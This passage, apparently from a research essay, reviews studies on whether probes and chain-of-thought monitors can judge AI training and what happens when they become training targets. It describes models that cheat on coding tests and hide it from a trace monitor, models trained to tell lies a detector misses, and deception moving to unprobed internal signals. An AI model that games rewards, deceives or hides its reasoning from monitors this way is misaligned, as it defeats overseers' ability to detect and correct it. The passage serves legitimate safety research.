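Both effects were measured fairly precisely, with κ values of 0.93 and 0.74, but the R² after correcting for noise was only 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could be released without a live test only if its clarity rating rose by 134 points, on a scale that ends at 100, so all 183 changes went to a live test.

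This is weak evidence about offline evaluations in general, because a clear headline doesn't necessarily attract clicks. It does show that the rule can screen out a precise but uninformative score.

### What a dataset for internal readouts would need

Evaluation scores grade a model's output rather than measure an internal signal, and the Upworthy changes were not made to an AI system. Schultzberg's statistics also apply to probes and reasoning traces, but his results do not show how well either would predict a change in behavior.

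A comparable dataset would need dozens or hundreds of changes of the same kind, each with a measured effect on the readout and on behavior, and a margin of error for both. Pooling different kinds of change can produce a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose that prompt edits lower both the readout and the outcome by 3 points on average, while model replacements raise both by 3. If the two effects are uncorrelated within each group and each has a variance of 1, the R² is zero within each group but 0.81 when equal numbers from each are pooled.

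The dataset would also have to include changes that looked bad on the readout. If developers ran behavioral tests only when the readout had improved, the record would cover a narrow range of readout effects. In one of Schultzberg's examples, applying the noise correction to such a record turned a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 1.

Finally, the outcome has to come from evidence that the readout doesn't use. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examined a score meant to detect, from the first 50 characters of each reply, when one model refuses a request and another does not. Its AUROC was 0.985 against labels from a keyword search of the same 50 characters, but 0.592 against judgments of the full replies. The second figure depends on how judges define refusal, but a more controlled experiment on factual questions also found a gap when the score and the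 label used the same short opening. A study of reasoning traces would have the same problem if it labeled a model's behavior from the trace that the monitor reads.

### Eighty-four fine-tuning runs

The closest existing dataset comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, to misbehave on unrelated questions too. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of four open models three times on each of seven datasets, for 84 runs.

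Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations. They measured how far this average had moved from the original model's along seven directions, which stand for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They also used GPT-4o to judge what share of the model's answers to a standard set of test questions were misaligned. They could therefore compare the change in the internal signal with the change in behavior at each checkpoint.

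Most of the movement was along a single axis, but the distance a run moved along it was not enough to judge the run. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved almost equally far, but one gave 4.0 percent misaligned answers and the other 29.2 percent. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues used all seven numbers to predict whether a checkpoint was dangerous, meaning that more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. They fitted the predictor on four datasets and tested it on the other three. It had an AUROC of 0.989, missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0 percent of safe ones. A predictor that used only the main axis missed 18.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven random directions missed 43.9 percent.

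They also fine-tuned each model on good and bad advice about extreme sports, using the same questions for both. In Llama, training on the good advice moved the activations 72 percent as far as training on the bad advice did, yet no model trained on good advice gave misaligned answers more than 0.5 percent of the time. The predictor gave false alarms on only 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints in this experiment, so it was not simply detecting that training had changed the model.

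This is the best evidence so far that an internal readout can be used to judge a treatment. It doesn't depend on showing that the movement causes the misalignment, and Nghiem and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause. But the 468 test checkpoints come from 36 runs on three datasets, so they represent far fewer than 468 independent treatments.

The results also depend on the model and its training staying similar to those the predictor was fitted on. The same type of predictor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it had not been fitted on. Refitting it on that model's runs reduced the share missed to 16.4 percent. The original predictor missed about 22 percent when training updated all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

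Nghiem and colleagues fitted the predictor to the effects of training, whereas an ordinary probe is fitted to individual answers. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters. A surrogate built by predicting the outcome from case to case, as in probe training, will generally give biased estimates of treatment effects if the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. Margueritte and colleagues instead choose the surrogate on which the treatment effects best match those on the outcome.

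### Other collections of treatments

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected many more treatments by downloading 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models. Other people had published these versions, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety. The researchers measured how much fine-tuning had raised or lowered each model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

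A probe was trained to predict whether a version of a model had become safer, riskier or neither. On versions it had not seen, the probe was right 66.4 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 50.9 percent for Gemma3-12B. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 64.6 and 53.7 percent of the time. The probe recognized the less common labels better than this guessing would, so it had learned something, but a developer could not rely on it to judge a new version.

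This probe learned to predict the shift directly from the fine-tuned model's activations. Nobody seems to have used the collection to test a fixed readout, such as an existing deception or refusal probe. That would mean running the readout on each original model and its fine-tuned versions, then comparing the changes in its output with the measured shifts in behavior. The dataset is public, so this would require new activations but no new fine-tuning.

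Smaller studies offer some evidence that a change in the signal predicts a change in behavior. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use and used a probe to measure how well each rewrite worked. Larger changes in the probe score were associated with more switches from deceptive answers to honest ones or refusals, especially in large models, though one smaller model showed no such trend. The study covered many prompts, but rewriting was the only kind of treatment it tested.

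*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly the directions for many different concepts feed into a model's output, before steering toward each concept. This measurement predicted how strongly steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. We should expect a close relationship here, because the measurement captures how the direction used for steering affects the output. A developer who retrains a model has no comparable reason to expect its probe scores and behavior to change together.

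## Signals used as training targets

None of the fine-tuning runs that Nghiem and colleagues monitored rewarded the model for a good reading of the signal. If a developer includes the reading in the reward, training will reinforce any change that improves the reading, whether or not the behavior improves.

Suppose a developer penalizes a model for every answer that a deception monitor flags, and the monitor never flags honest answers. If a share π of answers is deceptive and the monitor catches a share *t* of them, it flags a share π*t* of all answers. At first, 20 percent of answers are deceptive and the monitor catches 80 percent of those, so it flags 16 percent. Training can halve that figure in two ways:

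$$0.10\times0.80=0.08,\qquad 0.20\times0.40=0.08$$

On the left, the model deceives people half as often as before. On the right, it deceives them just as often, but the monitor catches half as many cases. The penalty is the same for both because it depends only on what the monitor catches. If deception also increases reward, for instance because it pleases the people who rate the answers, the change on the right produces a higher total reward.

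### Penalizing a model for planning to cheat

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on programming tasks in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the kinds of attempt that score well become more likely. An attempt scored well if the program passed its tests, and the model found ways to pass them without solving the task.

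GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60 percent of cases of this cheating from the monitored model's actions alone. It caught 95 percent when it could also read the model's reasoning trace, which often included an explicit plan to cheat.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so traces that revealed cheating earned less. Under light pressure, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly. Under stronger pressure, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its traces no longer revealed this and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

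The monitor's flags become rarer in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell when the training has started to do harm. Baker and colleagues could tell because they had a separate way to identify cheating, which they used only to evaluate the results. A developer with such a check for every task would have little need for the monitor.

### A lie detector in preference training

Training with a monitor can also succeed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies preference training, in which raters choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Raters who can't check an answer may prefer a pleasing lie. The proposed remedy is a lie detector that sends suspicious answers to more expensive raters who can recognize the lie.

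The dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the prompt.

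The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5 percent of the examples. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters' choices on the rest by giving an undetected lie a value of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a rater picks the lie is then

$$P(\text{lie chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{R_{\text{truth}}-R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

This comes to 73 percent for an undetected lie. For a detected lie, the formula gives 12 percent, but the paper reports about 5 percent. With either figure, the raters reward lies that the detector misses.

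Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. With DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers. With GRPO, it writes several new answers to each question, a reward model trained on the raters' choices scores them, and training shifts the model toward the best ones. GRPO therefore lets the model discover lies that score well. Three of the trained models show how much the results varied:

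| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85 percent of answers once the detector's hit rate fell below about 70 to 75 percent. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic hit rates.

A detector's average hit rate, measured on lies written before training, overstates how well it protects against lies after training. If every lie had the same chance *t* of detection, its average value would be 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*, which exceeds the value of a true answer only if *t* is below one third. A hit rate of 70 percent would then be more than enough to make lying worth less than telling the truth. The models lied even at hit rates well above one third, presumably because they had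 learned which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave found that the detector used in training almost never caught the trained models' lies.

How far training could move the model also mattered. GRPO maximizes

$$J=R-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *R* is the reward and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model, π₀. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero, while with a β below 0.05 about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 91 percent, β made much less difference.

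Lowering the detector's threshold raised the share of lies it caught from 68 to 91 percent, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent of true answers, and each false alarm leads to an expensive review. The higher threshold might therefore be better for flagging single cases, but in GRPO training it is the one that can produce a model that lies.

The detector in this experiment read the activations of the original model as it processed each answer, not those of the model in training, so the model in training could lower its score only by writing different text. If a developer trained a model against a probe on its own activations, training could also defeat the probe by shifting those activations, which the experiment did not test. Many of the lies that the detector missed scored well above typical true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also produced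 more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a lie detector with a hit rate above 90 percent, training on fixed pairs, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling. They are unsure whether this would work for frontier models. Their starting models were small and already trained to be honest, and developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties. A more capable reward model might also need fewer examples to learn to favor undetected lies. When they gave GRPO a stronger reward model, the trained models generally lied more at the same hit rate.

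### The advice to protect reasoning traces

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to give up some performance by not optimizing traces strongly, a loss they call a "monitorability tax". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations made a broader case for protecting traces. They point out that ordinary training rewards a model's answers for looking helpful and harmless. If the reward does not depend on the trace, the trace can still show an intention that the answer would not.

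Training can put pressure on the trace even when the reward calculation excludes it. The same weights usually produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to write answers that look good may make its traces look good too. People who see the trace may rate the answer differently, and a reward model then learns from their ratings. Developers can also apply pressure without any reward if they repeatedly use a monitor to find problems, change the training and start another run.

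Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's traces, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. If the results get worse during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They do not propose banning training on traces, and they think a developer might reasonably do it if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

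Rewarding sound reasoning steps might teach a model to reason more safely. This is an objection to any firm commitment never to train on the reasoning trace, because a developer who had made one couldn't use this method. Korbak and colleagues call it plausible, but far from clear, that such training would greatly improve a model.

Another objection is that traces may become less reliable even if developers don't train on them. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warns against focusing too much on this precaution. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on omissions in the older models' traces. Redwood thinks these inherited omissions and the spillover from training on answers could each matter more than a small amount of accidental training on traces.

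A faulty reward can also make traces less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a remedy that deliberately shapes the trace. After a first training run, the developer infers what the reward actually favored. In a second run, the developer gives the model a description of that objective while it works, then trains it to produce the same responses without the description, so that it learns to state the objective in its trace. This rewards disclosure instead of punishing incriminating text, but the developer would still need to check that the stated objective is the one driving the model's behavior.

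### What developers disclosed

Developers have accidentally exposed reasoning traces to the reward several times. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed such exposure in its pilot risk report for Claude Opus 4. The exposure apparently happened because the company had not decided whether to avoid it. A technical error later exposed fewer than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

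In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a larger training error. In about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward could see the model's reasoning trace. The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer's graphical interface, and some science and engineering. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have made Mythos Preview better at keeping secrets or reasoning without showing it.

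In August 2026, Anthropic revised the estimated share of episodes affected to 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). thezvi treats these figures as lower bounds because Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost every leak and then found more. According to thezvi, Anthropic now thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's traces substantially less monitorable, although it sees no evidence that they became less faithful.

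Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect it, scanned past training runs and found that the models grading some attempts had access to the traces. This affected 1.5 percent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that serious damage was unlikely, because access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the grades and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

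Redwood Research mostly agreed, but in its review described a problem these checks could miss. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the affected traces, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, the penalty would apply to 15 in every million of all attempts. That is too few to show up in a comparison of grades, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The monitorability score might not change, because it measures other behavior. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3 percent chance that training had suppressed signs of this sort.

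Developers can test directly whether the trace affects the reward. Redwood Research suggests changing only the trace in random training episodes and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty training tasks would have taken Anthropic a couple of weeks of one person's time.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that outsiders often cannot verify how much pressure training put on a model's reasoning traces, and that developers are unlikely to disclose it because their training methods are commercially sensitive. Davies and Bearman therefore ask developers mainly to report results, such as how many harmful actions a monitor misses. Publishing poor results may not change what a company does, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline in monitorability it had reported.

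Anthropic describes a way to learn from monitors without rewarding good readings. When a monitor reveals a problem, the company builds a small, separate test that reproduces it, then uses the test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, and the company doesn't use the original monitor to develop it. This reduces the pressure on the monitor but doesn't eliminate it, because the monitor's findings still influence which fixes the company adopts.

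### Would a causal readout be safer?

If a signal plays no part in producing a behavior, training can change the signal without affecting the behavior or the reward it earns. A causal signal should be harder to separate from the behavior, because suppressing the signal disrupts the behavior, at least at first.

Training against a signal can preserve the behavior through a different mechanism. Suppose a model deceives people whenever two internal signals, *u* and *v*, add up to more than 1, and a probe reads only *u*. At first *u* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.4. Ablating *u* leaves a total of 0.4 and stops the deception, so *u* passes a causal test. A penalty on *u* could then lead training to lower *u* to 0.1 and raise *v*, which the ablation had held fixed, to 1.1. The total is still 1.2, so the model still deceives people.

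Reasoning traces may remain more reliable after being used as training targets if the task requires the model to write out its work. Redwood Research expects training on traces to weaken a model's habit of writing out its reasoning more than its need to do so, so traces would lose the most reliability as a monitor of misbehavior that takes little thought.

Some of Mythos Preview's training had exposed its traces. Anthropic still found that replacing the traces with paraphrases did not hurt the model's performance on math problems, the only tasks tested, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the wording for those problems.

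The lie-detector experiment suggests that training can succeed even when the readout isn't causal. The detector read activations from a separate, unchanged copy of the model, so those activations could not have caused anything the trained model wrote. Training still produced mostly honest models when the detector caught enough lies. Researchers could test whether a causal readout adds protection by training copies of one model against two probes with the same hit rate, only one of which reads a signal that affects lying. They would then count each copy's lies without using either probe.
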